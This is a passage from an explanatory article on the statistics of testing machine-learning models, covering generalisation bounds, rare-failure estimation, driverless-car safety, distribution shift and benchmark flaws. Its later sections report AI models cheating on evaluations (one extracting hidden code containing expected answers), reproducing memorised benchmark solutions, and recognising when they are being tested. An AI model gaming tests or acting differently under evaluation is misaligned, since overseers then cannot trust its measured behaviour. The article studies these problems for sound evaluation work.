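The coin-flip argument assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the model. Suppose a team builds 1,000 models, each with a true error rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best will show an error rate of about 9% by luck, and the team will think it has found a better model.

The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So the probability that any of k measurements is off by ε or more is at most k times the limit for one. Solving for the margin as before gives

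ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points and holds for all the models at once, including the winner. Because k is inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly, and a million models would bring it only to 3.0 points.

A team that picks its model on a validation set and then measures it on a fresh test set gets back to a margin of error of 1.4 points. This is the mathematical reason for keeping two sets of data. If the team reuses the test set and looks at each score before deciding what to build next, k has to include every model it might have built, not just the ones it built.

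### Why a low training error proves so little

Training is also a way of choosing among models. A model with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 32 million bits in total, so training in effect picks one of 2^32,000,000 possible models. To apply the union bound with 1.2 million training examples, we take the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 22.2 million, divide it by 2.4 million (twice the number of examples), and take the square root. This gives a margin of about 3.

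An error rate is always between 0 and 1, so a margin of 3 does not rule out any error rate. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples, while 10,000 held-out examples give a margin of 0.014 for the same model.

Older theory has more refined measures of how flexible a set of models is, such as Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that bounds based on these measures are often vacuous for modern networks too, largely because the networks have so many parameters.

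Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* why a large class of cleverer calculations cannot fix this. They took a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". Ordinary image networks still learned to reproduce every training label. On new images, the networks could do no better than chance, because the random labels had no relation to the pictures.

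When trained on random labels, these networks had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%. When trained on the correct labels, they again had a training error of zero but did far better on new images. A bound that applies the same margin to every model a network could become therefore has to allow a gap of about 90 points between training and true error, because some of those models have one. A useful bound has to give a smaller margin to a model that learned real patterns than to one that memorised noise.

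### Paying for the length of the description

The union bound above divides the 5% risk of being wrong equally among all the possible models. Nothing requires an equal division. Suppose that before seeing the data we choose a way to write each model as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. We can then give a model whose string has C bits a share of δ/2^C. These shares add up to no more than δ, so the argument still works, and the margin for each model becomes

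ε = √( (C ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

A model with a short description has a small margin, however many parameters it had during training. If someone can compress the million-parameter model from 32 million bits to 10,000 without changing its outputs much, the margin on 1.2 million examples falls from 3 to 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

The random-label networks get no such benefit. A description of a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels has to contain the labels in some form, and each label takes 3.32 bits because the ten categories are equally likely. The description is therefore about 166,000 bits long, which gives a margin of 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for networks trained on random labels.

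PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this idea. Before training, the researcher assigns a probability to every possible model, called the prior. After training, they assign new probabilities, spread over a range of good models instead of placed on a single one, and the penalty depends on how far these are from the prior. If a parameter works equally well anywhere between 0.30 and 0.34, its third decimal place needn't add to the penalty. The compression bound is roughly the special case of choosing one model.

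The prior's effect is easiest to see when someone leaves a language model's parameters unchanged and searches only for a good prompt, the instructions given to the model along with the question. There are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. If all are equally probable in advance, the margin is 33 points with 1,000 examples, and with 100 it's too wide to guarantee anything. But most of those prompts are gibberish, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* uses more informative priors, which can tighten the bound if they favour the kind of prompt that turns out to work.

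### What the bounds now show for language models

Researchers usually measure a language model's loss in bits per token. A model that guesses evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first bound below that by training language models in a form that compresses well.

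*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss by counting the features the model uses instead of its parameters. These features number in the tens of thousands. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound for the smallest GPT-2 is 14.84 bits, while the measured loss is 7.37. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, the measured loss is 6.43, and guessing would give 17.97.

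These bounds are very loose. A loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 165 equally likely candidates, and a loss of 14.84 bits to choosing from about 29,000. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous, but the bound for Gemma, the larger model, is still below the loss from random guessing. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) also found that bounds can improve as models grow, if the training data grow with them.

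Bounds can be much tighter for a small change to an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies models that learn by attempting problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. The starting model is fixed in advance, so the description only has to cover what training changed.

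Language models choose their tokens partly at random, which makes the calculation harder, because the same prompt can lead to a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Zhu and colleagues generate the random numbers separately. For each possible token, they add a random number to the model's score and pick the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The output is then fully determined by the prompt, the model and the random numbers, so they can treat the random numbers as another part of the sampled input. For n training prompts and k sampled answers to each, their result is

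true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Here C is the compressed size of the change, in bits. With 10,000 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and C = 100, the deduction is about 8 points.

To get C that low, Zhu and colleagues first train a "teacher" model without any limit on its size. They then train a "student" to imitate it, letting the student differ from the starting model by very few numbers (as few as one), which they then round. The bound depends on the size of the final change, not on how they found it, so training the teacher adds nothing to the bound. On average, the students' changes compressed to about 1/15,000 the size of the teachers'. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy on four kinds of task.

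This is progress, since a bound within about ten points is useful, unlike one of 300 points. But the guarantee covers the student, and a developer would probably prefer to release the more accurate teacher. It also assumes that the starting model had not already learned from the same prompts, which is hard to rule out for public maths problems.

Held-out data, where they exist, are still better evidence than a compression bound. Zhu and colleagues point out that on labelled examples that played no part in choosing the model, the penalty for description length disappears, leaving only a Hoeffding term. A developer who can set aside 10,000 examples gets a margin of 1.4 percentage points without compressing anything. Compression bounds are mainly useful in practice when data are too scarce to hold any out. They are also interesting as a partial explanation of why models with so many parameters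 work on new data.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

An average error of 5% with a margin of 1.4 points is precise enough for comparing photo-sorting programs, but not for checking that a failure happens no more than once in a million uses. A tester will usually see no failures that rare, so we need to work out what seeing none proves.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

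(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points, but at that rate a service that answers a billion questions a day would fail 300,000 times daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure.

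### How far a driverless car has to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least this safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3.00/0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

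This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it's real).

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
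|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

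*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like RAND's use the bell curve (Gaussian distribution), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above. The figures in the billions do rely on the bell curve, but they involve dozens of deaths, enough for it to work well. The objection holds for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the bell-curve formula gives only 78 million miles as the distance needed to show an improvement, which can't be correct because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million.

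Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which puts the minimum distance at 272 million miles.

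We can't conclude that Waymo is close to proving that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers. The figure of 272 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The national rate is also a poor comparison, since it includes motorways and rural roads while Waymo's figures are for city streets.

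The evidence on more common kinds of crash is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or a death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could produce three crashes even if the long-run average were as high as about nine, which is still far below 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. RAND's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a 20% improvement, and detecting an improvement of 80% or 95% takes far fewer miles.

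In a post from September 2026, Waymo calls these data "unequivocal". The analysis is the company's own, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. The institute concluded that this crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

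These rates count every crash regardless of who caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. So the crash rate partly measures how other people drive, and individual reports contain information that the rate omits.

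A bigger problem is that the coin-flip argument holds only if the coin stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), notes that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company defends this by saying that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether the programme as a whole has made roads safer, but it doesn't prove that next month's version is as good as the average of the earlier ones. Waymo uses a separate review to approve each release.

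Because deaths are rare, one option is to concentrate testing on dangerous situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. It reports that the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method gets much more information from each simulated mile, but only about the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and a driverless car might also fail in other ways.

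### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing, which testers can often measure for a language model. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it. A tester can calculate that probability from the model's scores for each token, or estimate it by repeating the request many times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts failures that did not occur in testing by using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will include some with even higher ones. The method estimates how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

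Suppose we test 1,000 queries and find that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, while one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries also shrinks it by a third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. The behaviour could therefore realistically occur in wider use, even though 1,000 tests almost certainly would not have revealed it.

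Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line to these points and extend it. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the pattern here is the Gumbel distribution and give reasons to expect it.

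The forecasts were tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

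An error of a factor of ten is large, but someone deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether to expect a failure once a year or a thousand times a day. Rare failures also become likely over enough queries. If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts are weaker evidence than the rule of three in one respect. Both need independent trials from the right distribution, but the forecasts also need the straight line to continue beyond the data. Each forecast depends on ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different answer. If one query in 50,000 works by a different trick, a sample of 1,000 would probably miss it. The researchers also mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but is only a rough guide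 to whether the model would give useful instructions.

The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments involved attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. Someone who keeps rewording a request until it works doesn't draw queries at random from a fixed distribution, so the forecast probably underestimates what they can achieve.

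## When does a good held-out score mislead?

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 points for 10,000 examples, but only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the model has not seen them before, and the answers used for scoring are right. People also tend to assume, without support from the inequality, that two models with the same score are interchangeable, that a model gets its answers for sensible reasons, and that it will behave in use as it did in the test. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the score is high, and more test examples of the same kind don't reveal the problem.

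### Rebuilding a famous test set

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and for most of the 2010s it was the standard test for image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid workers to pick out those that showed the right object. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

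Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. Overuse of the old test set doesn't seem to explain it either, although researchers had tuned models on it for almost a decade. If overuse were the cause, newer models should have gained little on the new images, but each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models stayed in almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

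The researchers could show how easily this happens because they knew what fraction of workers had selected each picture. When they kept only the pictures selected most often, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they instead chose pictures to match the selection fractions in the original set, the models scored about 12 points lower. All the pictures were correctly labelled and came from the same pool, so the 14-point difference came from a selection rule that few people would think to ask about.

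Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that most of the drop came from a flaw in the matching. A fraction based on about ten workers is noisy, so a poor picture can get a high one by luck. The Flickr pool contained more poor pictures than ImageNet did, so more of its high fractions were due to luck. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. The correction makes the models look better, but the score is no more dependable, because a careful attempt to copy a distribution still missed by enough to move every score by about 12 points.

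### How far accuracy carries over to new data

The models kept their order on the new images, which is useful to someone who only wants to pick the best model. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether this holds more widely by training over 3,000 models and testing each on both familiar and changed data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. For satellite photographs from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. For photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, it explained 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for the rest.

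Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill s, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Under their assumptions,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With μ = 0 and σ² = 3, a classifier with skill 2 scores Φ(1), or 84%, and one with skill 1 scores Φ(0.5), or 69%. If a new test set is harder by 0.7 on average, they score 74% and 56%. Both scores fall and the order stays the same, with a smaller drop for the better classifier, much as in the ImageNet experiment.

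This works only if the same images are hard for every model. Miller and colleagues found an exception when models had to detect cancer in slides of lymph-node tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A model that depends on the colour of the stain will presumably do poorly on the new slides, while another may be barely affected.

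Models with better held-out scores can do worse when the data changes. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained networks on images of digits whose colour was a weak clue to the right answer, then tested them on digits where the clue was even weaker. When many training labels were wrong, the networks that did better on held-out images like the training ones did worse on the changed images. The same happened with satellite images, but not if training stopped before the networks had fitted all the wrong labels.

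The direct remedy is to collect fresh, labelled data from wherever the model will be used, but that evidence also goes out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays on two sets of patients from a single institution. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which extended 11 months later. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

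Labels are expensive, so researchers have also tried to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labelling it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares these methods and finds that they fail when some groups in the data don't follow a misleading pattern that is strong in the rest, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### Fifty networks with the same score

The tissue models differed in design, but even networks with the same design and training procedure can turn out differently, because their parameters start at random values and the training examples arrive in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

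In the nine-parameter edge detector, the second hidden unit is on only when the right-hand pixel is brighter. Suppose every pair in the training and test data is brighter on the left. The unit then always outputs zero, so training never changes its weight in the final sum from its random starting value. Two otherwise identical networks that started with this weight at 2 and −50 would get the same test score. Given the pair (0.2, 0.9), the first would compute z = 0.4 and report an edge, while the second would compute z = −36 and report none.

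D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, changing only the random seed. They also repeated the final stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger network already trained on hundreds of millions of images, varying only the random choices. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. One set used corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, and another, ObjectNet, showed familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

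The table gives the average accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation, a measure of how much the copies differed, in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
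| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones a five-point difference between two copies of ResNet-50 would not be unusual. On ObjectNet, the copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy, yet two of them gave different answers for about half the images on average. Two copies of BiT disagreed on about a quarter.

This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Their models varied widely in accuracy, so a few points of scatter made little difference to the trend. The trend is much less helpful to a developer choosing between good candidates with nearly equal scores.

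The medical examples are less clear-cut. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and found that their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, although there were only 287 of these images. The accuracy of ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also varied on different skin types. For most types the variation could have been chance, but for one it probably was not (p = 0.03), and the researchers call the result exploratory.

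A single comparison is not enough evidence for choosing one good model over another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to beat a rival method. That estimate left out differences between random seeds, and including them raises the evidence needed for such a claim.

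D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use and describe three kinds. A tester can score different groups separately, use data that differ in a known way, or change one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does. For example, they measured whether a language model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking".

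A stress test covers only a problem that somebody anticipated, and passing it is little evidence that a model will handle other problems. Among the copies of each network, accuracy on one kind of corruption did not reliably predict accuracy on another. A team that uses a stress test to pick the best of 50 copies needs fresh stress-test data to measure how well the chosen copy performs.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

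Sometimes a model can score well on the data by learning the wrong behaviour, and every model trained on that data is likely to learn it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

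The reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore score well. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If we pick one image of each kind at random, the program ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. In another 25% of cases, both images come from the same place, so the program ties them, and a tie counts as half. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test data.

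A network can easily learn to identify the source of an X-ray. When the researchers trained one to do this, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two institutions. One influential clue was the letter technicians place in the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but many other parts of the image also indicated the source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled new datasets with 10,000 patients from each institution and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was the same at both institutions, the network did about as well on Indiana data as on familiar data. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score on familiar data rose, but its score on Indiana data did not.

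The problem was already visible in the original test data, where the network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two places apart. Subgroup scores like these require no data beyond the test set, as long as someone has recorded the right groups. The Indiana score of 0.815 is no lower than either of them, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

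Once researchers have identified a misleading clue, they can train a network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) describes a network trained to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which can hint at how ill a patient is. This network did better than a standard one on X-rays from other hospitals. The method targets only the clue the researchers named, so the network can still use any others.

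Finding the affected examples without naming the clue is harder, but possible to some extent. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used bird photographs in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. A standard network was right only 57.3% of the time in the group with the worst results. Kumar altered the training images slightly and noted which ones the network then classified differently. These tended to be the birds on the unusual background, which the network had learned case by case rather than through a general rule. Giving such images more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% possible with background labels.

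Such fixes are hard to evaluate when the unusual group is small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used average subgroup accuracy on validation data to choose between corrected models. Those scores were well above the final test results, and choosing by them sometimes led to the wrong model. If a group has only two examples, a model can get both right by luck. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one standard test for spurious correlations did poorly on another. It recommends choosing a method by its results on the test that most resembles the problem at hand.

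### Leaked answers and faulty questions

In the examples so far, the test answers were right and the models had not seen them. Neither is safe to assume for language models. They train on huge amounts of public text, and many tests come from public sources, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. In each problem, a model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. Three engineers checked every problem before the set was released in 2024, and the set became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers individually reviewed each of 138 problems and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required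 details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, not the whole set. These were problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair problems are more common among those. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. If they were all impossible, no model could score above about 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. Because the audit started from failures, it could also easily miss the opposite fault, a test so weak that wrong solutions pass.

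OpenAI also found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail that was in the software's later release notes but not in the problem. OpenAI then used another model to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. When given only a problem's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the correct code. This shows that the models were trained on some of the problems or their solutions, but OpenAI doesn't report how many, so nobody can subtract the effect from their scores.

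OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems and seemed to have leaked less, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked them all and flagged 286. AI agents with a human supervisor examined the flagged tasks and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed. An independent audit of the whole set, described in a LessWrong discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable. That is a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks with tests that are too easy to pass.

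The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes, in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It might have benefited from weak tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

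Faulty tasks can thus raise or lower a score, so an audit that only counts them doesn't reveal the net effect. OpenAI now favours new, private tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing. This makes leaks less likely, but outsiders can't check the tasks for errors. The tasks may also still leak after people have used them for a while.

### Three results for one model

Even with sound tasks, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depended almost entirely on that decision (METR, 2026).

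METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates the human time for each task, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

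| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The range is so wide partly because there are few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) described a suite of 228 tasks, and only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts then removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

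METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the model does a task as instructed. The resulting score may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

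Publishing the result under each rule, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much it depends on the rule, but undetected cheating still counts as success under every rule.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A language model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. It doesn't require feelings or a plan. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, once used ordinary software to detect the conditions of an emissions test and reduce pollution only then. If a model's behaviour depends on recognising test inputs, adding more inputs of the same kind will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

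Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, mostly conversations and programming sessions. They showed each record to a model, asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and used the share of "test" answers as the record's score. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Given one record of each kind, Opus 4.6 would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so models released since then may well do better.

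These figures depend on details of the method. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model had produced the records of real use. All the models were more likely to classify Claude's records as real, so a pool with many Claude records could change the ranking.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so researchers look for evidence in the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments on deceptive behaviour. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that this model often understood exactly what a test was for. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks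 rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are minimums for how often the models recognised tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

To test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, some researchers have found the internal signals that accompany this awareness and strengthened or suppressed them while the model runs. Li and colleagues cite three such studies, one of them by Anthropic, in which this changed the model's behaviour on safety tests. That is good evidence of cause and effect, since the test stayed the same, but it doesn't show how differently an unaltered model behaves in real use. A model might behave better in a test because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

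*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside organisation that declined to judge whether an advanced model was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), because the model's frequent references to being tested made the results unreliable.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from records of real use. Li and colleagues' method also measures how easily models recognise each test, so developers can replace the most obvious ones. But later models may recognise tests that today's models do not. Researchers can also suppress the internal signal and repeat the test, but this works only if they have found the whole signal and changed nothing else.

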